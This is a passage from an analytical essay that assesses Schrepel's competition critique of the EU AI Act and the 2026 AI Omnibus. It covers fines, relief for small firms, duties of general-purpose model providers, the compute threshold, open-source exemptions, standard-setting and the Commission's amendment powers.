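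Schrepel's complaint about Article 14 is weaker. He reads it as requiring companies to ensure that the people who oversee a system always remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The provider only has to design the system so that they can remain aware of this, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A warning next to the credit score and some training material might be enough.

Meyers sees the Act's flexible terms as an advantage because they let companies choose a proportionate way to comply. But Meyers and colleagues concede that general rules can be harder for small firms to apply. A large company can ask its legal department to interpret a word like "sufficiently", while a start-up has to pay a law firm or guess. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) similarly calls the GDPR's lack of clarity a mistake the EU should not repeat.

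When the Commission asked a panel of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) about their difficulties with the AI Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and rules, and 12% named limited resources. Good guidance might therefore help more of them than another exemption would. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes online compliance checkers as a low-cost aid for developers without legal expertise. These tools may help a start-up identify its duties, but the start-up still has to carry them out.

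### Maximum fines

Schrepel worries about vague terms partly because the fines are high. For a prohibited practice, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of most other duties, it is €15 million or 3%. He does not mention that SMEs face the lower of the two figures in each case.

The Omnibus extended this rule to SMCs, but not for prohibited practices. According to WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda*, SMCs can have up to 750 staff and up to €150 million in turnover. The table shows the maximum fines for three invented companies.

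| Company | Annual turnover | Breach of high-risk duties | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | €2 million | €60,000 | €140,000 |
| SMC | €100 million | €3 million (€15 million without the relief) | €35 million |
| Large firm | €10 billion | €300 million | €700 million |

For high-risk duties, all three companies now risk at most 3% of their turnover. The SMC risks far more if it breaks a prohibition, because the maximum fine of €35 million is 35% of its turnover. The maximum also jumps when a growing company stops counting as an SME. With a turnover of €50 million, it rises from €3.5 million to €35 million for a prohibited practice. Schrepel's concern about fines therefore now applies mainly to mid-sized companies whose practices are close to those prohibited by Article 5.

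### Relief for smaller companies

In his 2023 draft, Schrepel proposed tying a company's duties to its number of users, with the strictest duties only for the most successful companies. This suits online platforms, where a larger audience usually means more harm, but it works less well for credit scoring. A start-up that sells its tool to five banks has only five users, yet the tool may be used to score a million loan applicants. Counting the people affected would be fairer, but it could still exempt a system from the strictest duties because only one hospital uses it, even if its errors could kill a patient.

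The Commission claims that uniform duties are strictly necessary, but Schrepel points out that the Act exempts military AI. He argues that if this exception is possible, the duties could also have been more gradual. However, the military exemption exists largely because national security is a matter for the member states, and that reason doesn't apply to a small lender.

The legislators did not adopt Schrepel's proposal, but they let SMEs use a simplified form for the technical documentation. He calls this insufficient because it is the only such exception among the core requirements for high-risk systems. It is the only one among those requirements, but the 2024 Act offers relief elsewhere. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists, among other measures, dedicated channels for SMEs' questions and a simplified quality management system for companies with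 fewer than ten employees.

SMEs also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test AI under an authority's supervision before selling it. Schrepel doubts that many will want to use them. He objects that an authority must approve the plan for any test under real-world conditions, and that participants must give documented consent. But the provisions he cites, Articles 60 and 61, cover tests outside sandboxes. A company inside a sandbox must still agree a plan with the authority, so his objection about bureaucracy partly holds. The Omnibus lets companies combine this plan with the one for real-world testing. It also gives member states until August 2027 to have a sandbox running, so the empirical studies Schrepel asks for will take a while.

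The Omnibus made three other changes for smaller companies besides the lower fines:

- SMCs may use the simplified documentation form too (Article 11), which the Commission has to provide.
- The quality management system must be proportionate to the provider's size, with SMEs and SMCs singled out, but without loss of rigour (Article 17).
- All SMEs, and no longer only the smallest, may simplify parts of that system, provided that they have no partner or linked enterprises (Article 63).

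The change to Article 63 could matter most. If the Center for Data Innovation was right about what a quality management system costs, simplifying it could save a start-up far more than a shorter form would. The European Commission expected about 7,000 more companies to benefit. But the condition about partner enterprises excludes some obvious candidates. For example, the start-up would no longer qualify if one of the five banks bought 30% of it.

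None of this changes the requirements for data quality, accuracy or human oversight. Meyers thinks these substantive requirements are the real burden of the Act, and that reducing paperwork will not remove it. If he is right, the Omnibus does more to address Schrepel's complaint about documentation than his complaint about cost.

### The case for equal duties

The best reason to keep the substantive duties unchanged for smaller developers is that a person wrongly refused a loan is harmed just as much when the software comes from a small company. Product safety law works the same way, and a small toymaker may not sell toys that children can choke on. An exemption could also hurt start-ups, because a bank that has to answer for its lending decisions may prefer to buy from a larger supplier that had to test for bias.

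The civil society organisations that Hacker and colleagues interviewed mostly defended the Act. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, objected that people were predicting damage to innovation before anyone knew how the rules would work in practice. Even so, the organisations suggested a moratorium for SMEs rather than a delay for everyone.

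Schrepel says costly safety measures make it less attractive to enter the market, but he does not say they are wrong. One can accept his point and still want every loan applicant to have the same protection, since the provider does not have to bear the whole cost. If a member state paid for the start-up's bias testing, the start-up would be better able to compete with the banks' own software, and the applicants would lose nothing.

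## General-purpose models, technical standards and the power to amend the rules

If the credit-scoring start-up builds its tool on another company's language model, it is responsible for a component it did not make and may not fully understand. Schrepel thinks the duties the AI Act places on the model's maker distort competition much as the high-risk rules do.

### What model providers have to do

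Article 53 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model, which authorities can ask to see. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. They must also have a copyright policy that respects rights holders who opt out of text and data mining, and summarize the training data using a template from the AI Office.

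artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists the extra duties for models with systemic risk, such as evaluation and incident reporting. As part of the evaluation, providers must attack the model to find its weaknesses. They must also secure both the model and its physical infrastructure.

Schrepel first objects that the definition of a GPAI model is vague. It refers to "significant generality" and a "wide range of distinct tasks" without saying how much generality is significant or how wide the range must be. Recital 98 in the preamble helps a little by saying that models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) should count as general if they were also trained on a large amount of data in a certain way (IEU Monitoring, 2024).

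The European Commission has since offered a clearer test. According to its *General FAQ*, its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions; a large model that can only transcribe speech, for example, might not qualify. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but most developers can now tell whether their models qualify without going to court.

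His second objection is that small providers again have to pay for detailed documentation and guess whether it will give their customers a "good understanding" of the model. The guess is easier than he suggests, because Annex XII lists the minimum information required, such as the model's acceptable uses and the origin of its training data. A provider can work through the list without testing its customers' knowledge.

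Schrepel also treats this information only as a burden on the company that supplies it. But it benefits the start-up, which without Article 53 would have to bargain for the same facts with a much larger company. The AI Omnibus strengthened the start-up's position. Under the amended Article 25(4), a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, and authorities can now fine it for failing to do so.

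### The compute threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act sets the systemic-risk threshold at 10^25 operations, which some copies of Schrepel's guide print as "1025", without the superscript.

A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the fragments of text that a model learns from. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

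| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^23 | GPAI model, below the systemic-risk threshold |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | GPAI model, below the systemic-risk threshold |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Just above the systemic-risk threshold |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Above the systemic-risk threshold |

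The two models with 70 billion parameters are the same size, but one crosses the line because it learned from more data.

The start-up is very unlikely to become a model provider by accident. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Adapting the first 70-billion-parameter model with a billion tokens of lending records would take about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or one 15,000th of the original. The start-up would have to train on over five trillion tokens to pass the threshold, and even then it would only have to document its own changes.

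The threshold resolves part of Schrepel's objection for companies that train their own models. The European Commission has estimated that reaching 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros, and a company with that much to spend can probably afford to report incidents. But the threshold exempts smaller models only from the duties in Article 55. A ten-person laboratory that trains the 7-billion-parameter model in the table has the same basic duties under Article 53 as the maker of a model ten times as large. According to the preamble, small companies should have simplified ways to comply, but Article 53 contains no exemption for them.

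Computation is also an imperfect guide to a company's size. In April 2024, Schrepel counted four models above the threshold: Gemini Ultra, GPT-4, Mistral Large and Inflection 2. The last two came from start-ups, although well-funded ones.

That count is long out of date. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) puts the number at more than 30, citing the research group Epoch AI. A month earlier, Tech Jack Solutions had reported only 12 "notable" models in Epoch AI's database. Both figures are second-hand and may measure different things, but even the lower one is three times Schrepel's. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

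As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold catches more companies, including some with less money than those it caught in 2024. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue in the notification that its model does not belong in the category. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end, but until then the provider has to comply. The provider also needs evidence of how its model compares with the most advanced ones, and a large laboratory can produce that evidence more easily.

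### Open models

Releasing a model under a free and open-source licence exempts the provider from only some of the GPAI provisions, though Schrepel writes that it is the only way for companies to avoid them. The provider no longer has to write the documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, and a provider from outside the EU does not need a representative there. Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk.

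To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. According to the Commission, the provider may not charge for the model either.

Schrepel objects that this test is purely technical and binary, whereas openness is a matter of degree. He has worked with the economist Jason Potts on measuring the openness of foundation models. In his view, a good measure should also cover how a project is run, including who may contribute, how contributors share credit and revenue, whether they can leave, and how they settle disputes. He expects the Act to exempt some models that are not genuinely open and to deny the exemption to some that are.

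This point has some merit, since a provider can qualify without publishing its training data or giving outsiders any say in the next version. But his criteria fit the purpose of the exemption poorly. The start-up needs to know how the model works and where it fails, and it would not learn that from a fair procedure for settling disputes between contributors. A yes-or-no test is also easier for a small developer to apply than a score with a dozen components.

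Schrepel's criteria make more sense as a guide to competition. If a provider closes the next version of its model, a start-up that relies on the old one can keep using and developing it, but may fall behind. A competition agency that wants to know how far an open model limits its maker's market power should therefore look at more than the licence. Schrepel welcomes the exemption despite its flaws, because open models are more transparent and rivals can build their own versions of them.

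### Who writes the standards

Schrepel's argument about industry capture starts with how companies show compliance. If a provider of a high-risk system follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider that chooses its own method gets no such presumption and must justify its choices against the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Schrepel expects most companies to follow the standards because this is cheaper and safer.

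For some products, following standards can also save the cost of an outside assessment. Some sector laws let a manufacturer skip this assessment if it follows the sector's standards. The amended Article 43 allows this only if the manufacturer also follows AI standards, or Commission specifications, that cover all the high-risk requirements.

All this gives considerable influence to the people who write the standards. They work in committees of the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and a large company can more easily spare an engineer for years of meetings than a start-up can. If the large company's testing method becomes the standard, the company can carry on as before while its smaller rivals have to change. According to the EU's regulation on standardisation, small firms are sometimes under-represented. Schrepel considers the regulation's call for "appropriate" representation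 too vague, and he finds the internal workings of the standards bodies opaque.

In his 2023 draft, Schrepel proposed that standards under the AI Act should be valid only if SMEs held at least a third of the seats in the bodies adopting them. Legislators did not adopt the proposal. It would have been hard to apply because national delegations, not companies, cast the formal votes in CEN and CENELEC. A quota might work better in the groups that draft the text, but a start-up with a reserved seat would still need someone to send. Paying small firms for their experts' time would probably help more.

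The Commission can also limit capture to some extent. A standard creates a presumption of compliance only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission can also write its own common specifications if the standards are late or inadequate.

So far, the bigger problem has been that the standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

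It is therefore too early to say whether large companies have captured the standard-setting process. The first standard covers quality management systems. Setting one up could be among a start-up's largest costs, so this standard would be a good place to look for signs of capture. Without standards in the meantime, each company has to interpret the Act for itself, which may hurt small firms more than standards written by large ones would.

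### The code of practice

There is no harmonised standard for GPAI models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. Providers can instead follow a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting model providers and many others.

Schrepel says that following an approved code gives providers of models with systemic risk a presumption of compliance. This was already wrong under the 2024 text. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists, but it grants the presumption only to those who follow a standard. Recital 41 of the Omnibus confirms that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". In a dispute, a company can therefore offer the fact that it followed a code as evidence of compliance, but the law does not presume that it complied.

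By August 2025 the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The participation of smaller developers suggests that complying with the code is not prohibitively expensive, although some of them have no model with systemic risk and so face only its less demanding parts.

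Signing had a practical advantage in the first year, because the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That period ended in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began.

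### How easily the rules can change

Finally, Schrepel complains that if these rules harm competition, the Commission can do little about it. He says it can change the list of high-risk uses on its own, but changing the prohibitions, the GPAI rules or the duties themselves requires new legislation. He notes that the original proposal also let the Commission update the definition of AI, but the legislators removed that power.

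Article 97 of the AI Act lists more powers for the European Commission than Schrepel accounts for. The Commission uses them by adopting delegated acts, which amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law.

| Provision | What the Commission can change |
|---|---|
| Article 2(13), new in 2026 | Duties for AI in certain regulated products, if sector law protects people at least as well |
| Article 6(6) and (7) | Conditions for exempting a listed use from the high-risk category |
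| Article 7(1) and (3) | The list of high-risk uses, by adding, modifying or removing them |
| Article 11(3) | Contents of the technical documentation for high-risk systems |
| Article 30(2), new in 2026 | Codes that describe which AI systems an outside assessor may assess |
| Article 43(5) and (6) | Assessment procedures, and which high-risk uses need an outside assessor |
| Article 47(5) | Contents of the declaration of conformity |
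| Article 51(3) | The compute threshold and other indicators of systemic risk |
| Article 52(4) | Criteria for designating models with systemic risk |
| Article 53(5) and (6) | Contents of the GPAI documentation and methods for measuring what goes into it |

Several of these powers are directly relevant to Schrepel's complaints. The Commission can revise the contents of the technical documentation, his main example of an uneven cost, but only to keep up with technical progress. It can also change the compute threshold, as he mentions when discussing GPAI models. Since the Omnibus, it can also limit some of the duties for certain regulated products. That power would not help the credit-scoring start-up, whose system is high-risk because of its use.

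Schrepel is right about the core of the law, however. The Commission could not exempt small firms from the documentation duty or repeal a prohibition, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislators. Delegated acts can also increase companies' obligations as well as reduce them. For example, the Commission could use Article 43 to require an outside assessment of credit-scoring systems, which would raise the start-up's costs.

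A delegated act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

The compute threshold shows that a formal power to amend the rules may achieve little. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, and the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 keeps the figure at 10^25, almost two years after the Commission received the power to change it.

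Full legislation turned out to be faster. The AI Omnibus took just over eight months from the European Commission's proposal to its entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original Act. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the member states' representatives confirmed the compromise text on 13 May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

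This weakens Schrepel's claim that the Act's problems are locked in, but the circumstances were unusual. The high-risk duties were about to start and the standards were missing, so legislators had an obvious problem and a fixed deadline. If the Act slowly drives small firms out of a market, legislators will have no such deadline, and the remaining companies may have little interest in changing the rules.

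Quick amendments can also harm competition. A start-up that paid for compliance work in time for August 2026 spent money that a rival could keep for another sixteen months. If companies come to expect such delays, it makes sense to wait, but waiting is riskier for a small firm whose customers want proof of compliance before they buy.
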